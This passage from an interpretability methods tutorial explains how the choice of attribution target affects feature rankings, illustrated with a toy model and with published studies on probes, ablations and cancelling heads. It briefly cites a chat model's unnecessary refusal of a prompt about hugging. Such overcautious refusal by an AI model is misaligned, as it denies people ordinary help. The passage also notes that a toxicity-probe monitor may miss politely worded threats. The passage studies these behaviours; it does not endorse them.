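A probe can succeed because the activations contain the relevant information, even if nothing later in the model uses it. In the toy model, the graph for the fifth coordinate looks the same whether or not a later layer uses that coordinate. So attribution to a probe can't establish that the model uses the concept, even if the features look convincing.

Palit and colleagues never intervene on the direction itself. They chose differences between averages because earlier work found that these directions affect outputs more than those found by logistic regression. That makes it more plausible that the model uses their direction, but there is a simple way to test this directly. Since θ has length 1, replacing x with x − (θ · x)θ at the probe's layer sets the score to zero and leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged. If the model then behaves differently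 on toxic prompts but not on ordinary ones, the direction matters. Deleting features doesn't test the same thing, because each feature also writes in other directions.

The short research project described in *finding features causally upstream of refusal* relied on earlier evidence that chat models refuse requests by computing a particular direction in the residual stream. It used the gradient of that direction with respect to early activations to find the features that produce it. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature was one for "sexual content", which suggests a reason for an unnecessary refusal.

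Even when a model uses a direction found by a probe, the probe's name may not describe what the direction represents. Palit and colleagues argue that pairing abusive sentences with cleaned-up versions isolates the intent to harm, because the topic stays the same. But the cleaning removes the offensive words, so a detector of those words could also separate the pairs. Their feature analysis suggests that the probe relies on such words. Two features in the first layer carry most of the signal, one active on insults about people's intelligence and the other on expletives and slurs. When either is active, the predicted score moves by more than 17 points.

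The graph is useful to someone who uses the probe as a monitor, whether or not the model uses the direction. The monitor's decision depends on the probe's score, so the graph shows why the monitor flagged a prompt. Here it suggests that the toxicity probe might miss politely worded threats, which a developer can check by running the probe on some.

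## Checking whether a finding depends on the target

Any target, whether a token, a group of tokens or a probe, produces a complete ranking of features, but the ranking doesn't show whether another reasonable target would have changed it. Five checks can show this, and their order matters because the first catches arithmetic mistakes that would make the others meaningless.

### Confirm that the parts sum to the target

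If the completeness test fails by the same amount on every prompt, a bias is usually missing. A gap that varies from prompt to prompt suggests a missing component or the wrong normalization scale. A wrong scale multiplies all the feature scores on a prompt by the same factor, so it preserves their order on that prompt but distorts averages over prompts.

Attributions can also sum exactly to the target and still leave much of it unexplained, because the sum includes error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their model completes with "telephone". Both graphs pass the completeness test. In the one built with a cross-layer transcoder of ten million features, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traces back to the words of the prompt. In the one built with the same number of ordinary transcoder features, only 37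 per cent does, and the rest starts at error nodes. If most of the influence starts at error nodes, the graphs for two targets can agree on the visible features and still miss most of the mechanism.

*DifFRACT* notes that a graph that passes may still mispredict what happens in the original model, so the fourth check involves running that model.

### Recompute with a second target

The second target should cancel something that the first one keeps. Agreement is not evidence that a finding holds across targets if the two targets always give the same result. For example, probability and log-probability always rank features identically on a single prompt, and raw and demeaned logits are the same if the model's unembedding vectors were centred on loading.

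A better pair of targets is the demeaned logit and the difference between the target token's logit and that of its highest-scoring alternative. The demeaned logit keeps features that promote a whole class of plausible answers, while the logit difference removes them. For a probe, the equivalent pair is the score on one prompt and the difference in score between that prompt and a matched one.

A graph by Ameisen and colleagues illustrates how attribution scores could change with the target. Their model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One route runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. Another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features that raise the logit of basketball and lower that of football. Both routes have positive scores when the target is the demeaned logit of "basketball". If the target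 were the logit of "basketball" minus that of "football", the sport route should lose most of its score and the Jordan route's score should rise.

A finding fails this check if its main feature no longer ranks near the top when the target changes. For example, the claim that "say a sport" features caused the answer "basketball" would need narrowing, because those features explain why the model named a sport but not why it named basketball. The narrower claim may still be true and interesting.

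### Compare the top features and their signs

Comparing two rankings by eye is unreliable, so it helps to put each feature's two scores side by side. A few patterns cover most cases when the vocabulary is large.

| Demeaned logit | Target minus rival | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive and similar | The feature raises the target specifically |
| Positive | Near zero | It raises the target and the rival together |
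| Near zero | Negative | It raises the rival |
| Positive | Negative | It raises both, and the rival more |

The last row is the most likely to lead to a false claim. A feature's score is positive for the demeaned logit and negative for the logit difference exactly when its effect on the target's logit is larger than its average effect over the vocabulary but smaller than its effect on the rival's logit. In the toy model, the feature that adds 2 to Paris and 4 to London scores 0.5 for the demeaned logit and −2 for the difference.

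Researchers often summarise the comparison as the overlap between two top-20 lists. A prompt of ten tokens has roughly 1,000 active features in the 18-layer model, so two random lists of 20 would share about 0.4 features on average. An overlap of 12 is far above chance, but eight features on each list still change with the target, and the finding may depend on one of them.

The comparison between targets should use scores from before pruning, since a feature can be missing from one of two pruned graphs because it fell just below the cut-off. The threshold has a large effect on which nodes remain. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues kept 55 nodes at their default threshold of 80 per cent and 137 at 90 per cent. The comparison should also use signed edges, since influence scores have no sign.

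### Ablate the features that disagree

Ablation means removing a feature's contribution and running the model again. At this stage, it is enough to ablate the features whose rank or sign changed, plus one or two that did not change, for comparison. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend collecting the results in one large table with a row for each experiment and a column for each metric. For the toy model, that table gives the change in each metric when one feature is deleted.

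| Deleted | Raw logit of Paris | Demeaned logit of Paris | Paris − London | Probability of Paris | KL divergence | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Paris |
| B ("say a capital") | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.050 | Paris |
| C ("France") | −2 | −1.5 | −2 | −0.45 | 0.474 | London |
| D ("Britain") | 0 | +0.25 | +1 | +0.12 | 0.076 | Paris |

The three logit columns are the attribution scores with their signs reversed, so a researcher who attributed to the raw logit and then checked only the raw logit after each deletion would conclude that A matters most. The other columns show that this conclusion is wrong. Every measure should therefore come from the same run, including those the researcher didn't attribute to.

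A circuit can pass on the measure used to find it without behaving like the full model. *Explaining the Explainer* (Van Breda and Acar, 2026) reports two such circuits in a symbolic regression transformer, a model that reads data points and writes a formula that fits them. The study looked for small sets of components that were enough to make the model write a given operator, such as the logarithm. For the logarithm, one search aimed to preserve the operator's normalised logit score. It found a circuit of 47 components that scored 0.23, within the tolerance of the full model's 0.31. But on the test formulas this circuit never ranked the logarithm first, although the full model did so 31 per cent of the time. Another search, which aimed to preserve accuracy, found a circuit of 50 components that ranked the logarithm first 66 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the full model.

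#### When an ablation confirms too much or too little

In an attribution graph, an edge between two features is a linear effect along fixed paths. Ameisen and colleagues warn that if the experimenter also freezes the attention patterns, removing the first feature will almost necessarily change the second as the graph predicts. That change therefore does little to confirm the graph. The experiment instead tests whether the change in the second feature goes on to affect a third, and then the output.

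Freezing attention during the ablation also hides any effect a feature has by changing where heads attend. Repeating the ablation with attention free to change takes little extra work. If the effect is much larger the second time, the feature probably works mainly by changing attention.

A missing effect is harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backup components often make up for a deleted one, and cite McGrath and colleagues, who found compensation of about 70 per cent. A feature that adds 2 to a logit might then appear to add only 0.6. Several features may also share one role. In the graph for the made-up acronym, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the single "say _A" feature and the output hardly changed, but setting the feature to minus five times its original value did have an effect. Part of the reason is that the feature acts through later "say DA" features.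 It is therefore better to delete groups of similar features before concluding that a high score was wrong.

### Repeat over prompts

One prompt isn't enough to tell whether a feature has a consistent role or happened to help once. But averaging over prompts makes the result depend on the target in a new way. Log-probability scores shrink when the model is certain, so confident prompts contribute little to the average. With logit differences, the prompts with the largest gaps instead contribute the largest scores.

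Suppose features M and N get these logit-difference scores on three prompts.

| Prompt | Total of absolute scores | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

Feature N has a higher average score than feature M, 2 against 0.6, although it scored zero on two of the three prompts. If each prompt's scores are first divided by the sum of their absolute values, M averages 40 per cent and N 22 per cent. However, this gives a prompt on which every score is tiny as much weight as any other. Reporting both averages, along with the number of prompts on which each feature had the expected sign, helps show when one prompt is responsible for a result. Leaving out one prompt at a time and checking whether the ranking holds also helps show this.

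Individual features may also be too narrow to average. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A "say 'during'" mechanism would look weak in any average over single features, because different features promote the word on different prompts. Grouping features by role before averaging avoids this, but the grouping is a matter of judgement, so the researcher should fix it before seeing the scores.

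The set should also include prompts on which the finding ought to disappear. Chen and colleagues did this for the John-and-Mary task, where one name appears twice. Their method gave strong credit to the first mention of that name and suppressed it at the second. The pattern was absent in control prompts with three different names, as expected if it reflects the model detecting a repetition.

### Testing a whole ranking against ablations

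The most thorough version of the fourth check is to ablate everything. Ameisen and colleagues did so on 20 prompts, removing each feature in turn and measuring the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it. They then asked which of three numbers best predicted the result:

- the feature's activation
- the weight of its direct edge to the logit
- its influence, which includes paths through other features

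Influence predicted the effects best, followed by direct edges and then activation. The measure was the correlation between the logarithm of each predictor and the logarithm of the KL divergence, averaged over the prompts. The paper plots these correlations for different ranges of ablated layers but doesn't give their values in the text, so the ordering is easier to cite than the size of the gaps.

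Logarithms make sense here because, for small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of a feature's effect on the logits, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. But they also give a proportional difference between two negligible features as much weight as the same difference between two large ones. Most active features have small effects, so a good correlation mostly shows that influence predicts the right order of magnitude across hundreds of features, and it could still rank the top ten incorrectly.

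Using KL divergence as the measure also favors some targets over others. Like influence, KL divergence covers every likely token and ignores the direction of a change. A logit difference is meant to ignore most of the vocabulary, so it could do poorly on this test even if it perfectly captures the contrast it was chosen to measure.

The experiment compared ways of following effects through the graph, not output targets. It supports counting indirect paths, but it can't settle whether to use a demeaned logit, a logit difference or a log-probability. In the toy model, D ranks higher than B by KL divergence and by absolute log-probability score, but lower by influence. The same experiment could compare the candidate targets directly, with a column for each. On a ten-token prompt, this takes about 1,000 runs of the model, regardless of how many targets are compared.

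Ameisen and colleagues also tested influence between pairs of features. They removed one feature, recorded how much each later feature's activation changed, and found an average rank correlation of 0.72 between these changes and the graph's predictions. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no effect, or the reverse. Some of that agreement may be nearly automatic, because the ablation covered the layers just after the removed feature, where direct effects are guaranteed to appear. *DifFRACT* runs a similar test on an image model, using the 30 strongest features in each graph, which gives 870 ordered pairs.

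### Errors that no target removes

#### Later layers that erase a contribution

A component can write something to the residual stream that later layers delete. Direct logit attribution still gives the component its full score because it skips those layers.

Janiak and colleagues found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers. They measured how much of one vector b remains in another vector a with the ratio

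(a · b) / ‖b‖²

which is 1 if b is fully present and 0 if it is gone. For head 0.2, the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91 per cent of the output of head 0.2. When the researchers stopped those heads from reading that output, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal was a response to what head 0.2 had written.

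Changing the target doesn't help because the ratio between the heads' scores stays the same. If head 0.2 writes b and later heads together write −0.91b, then for any target vector t, head 0.2 scores b · t and the later heads score −0.91(b · t). If b · t is 4, a ranking will show one head with 4 and several others adding up to about −3.6, although the net effect of all these heads is only about 0.4.

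To see whether this misleads in practice, Janiak and colleagues built four prompts whose answers match what head 0.2 writes. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom", ahead of "top" by a logit difference of 1.07. Direct logit attribution assigned a substantial part of that gap to head 0.2. But the head's score hardly changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text 300 times. Since the head favours "bottom" whatever the text is about, it can't be the reason the model chose that word here. The same replacement greatly changed the scores of the four highest-scoring heads on each prompt.

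This evidence comes from one head in one small model, but the same replacement is an easy check to run anywhere. Janiak and colleagues also recommend using prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant contribution helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

Attribution graphs partly account for later components cancelling a feature's output. Their edges include paths through frozen attention heads, so if a later head reads the feature's output and writes its negative, the edge already includes that subtraction. When an MLP cancels the output, the cancellation appears as separate features with negative scores, and pruning can remove those features while keeping the one they cancel.

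#### Ranking components one at a time

Van Breda and Acar's symbolic regression study tested a different shortcut, which ranks components by how much the logit or the accuracy changes when each is removed on its own. They then rebuilt the model from nothing by adding components back in that order. For the sine operator, adding the first 50 components produced no improvement, and the circuit needed almost all the components to match the full model. Other operators and another way of removing components gave the same pattern. Searching over whole sets of components gave smaller circuits (52 and 57 components for sine), as did removing components cumulatively.

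They call the shortcut direct logit attribution, a name that usually means projection onto unembedding vectors. Their result is therefore evidence against ranking components by their separate effects, and weaker evidence about projection. It also comes from an unusual model with a vocabulary of about 20 tokens, in which even the best circuits used 40 to 78 per cent of the components.

The flat start is weaker evidence against the ranking than it looks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which an output needs both of two inputs. Removing either one from a working model destroys the output, but restoring either one alone to a broken model doesn't bring it back. If sine needs about 50 components together, even a perfect ranking could show no gain until most of them are restored. The number of additional components the ranking needed after that is stronger evidence. Van Breda and Acar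 also note that their cut-off for a finished circuit is arbitrary, and that another choice could change the circuit sizes considerably.

### What to report

A reader can repeat these checks only if the report of an attribution includes five things:

- The target, as a formula. Chen and colleagues do this in one line: the token's unembedding vector minus the vocabulary average, rescaled by the final normalization.
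- The foil or baseline, how the researchers chose it, and the foil's probability. For integrated gradients, the baseline is the set of activations at the start of the path.
- The tokens covered. For a graph, this means the number of logit nodes and their total probability.
- The normalization, including whether the final scale was frozen, whether the software centred the unembedding vectors, and how the researchers rescaled scores before averaging over prompts.
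- The ablation measure, with what replaced the feature, which layers the change covered and whether attention could respond.

For the toy model, the target is the logit of Paris minus the logit of London on one prompt, where the model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.657 and 0.242. The model has no normalization, and the scores are not rescaled. Deleting a feature means setting its activation to zero. The table of deletions shows how each deletion changes the three logit measures, the probability of Paris, the KL divergence and the top token.
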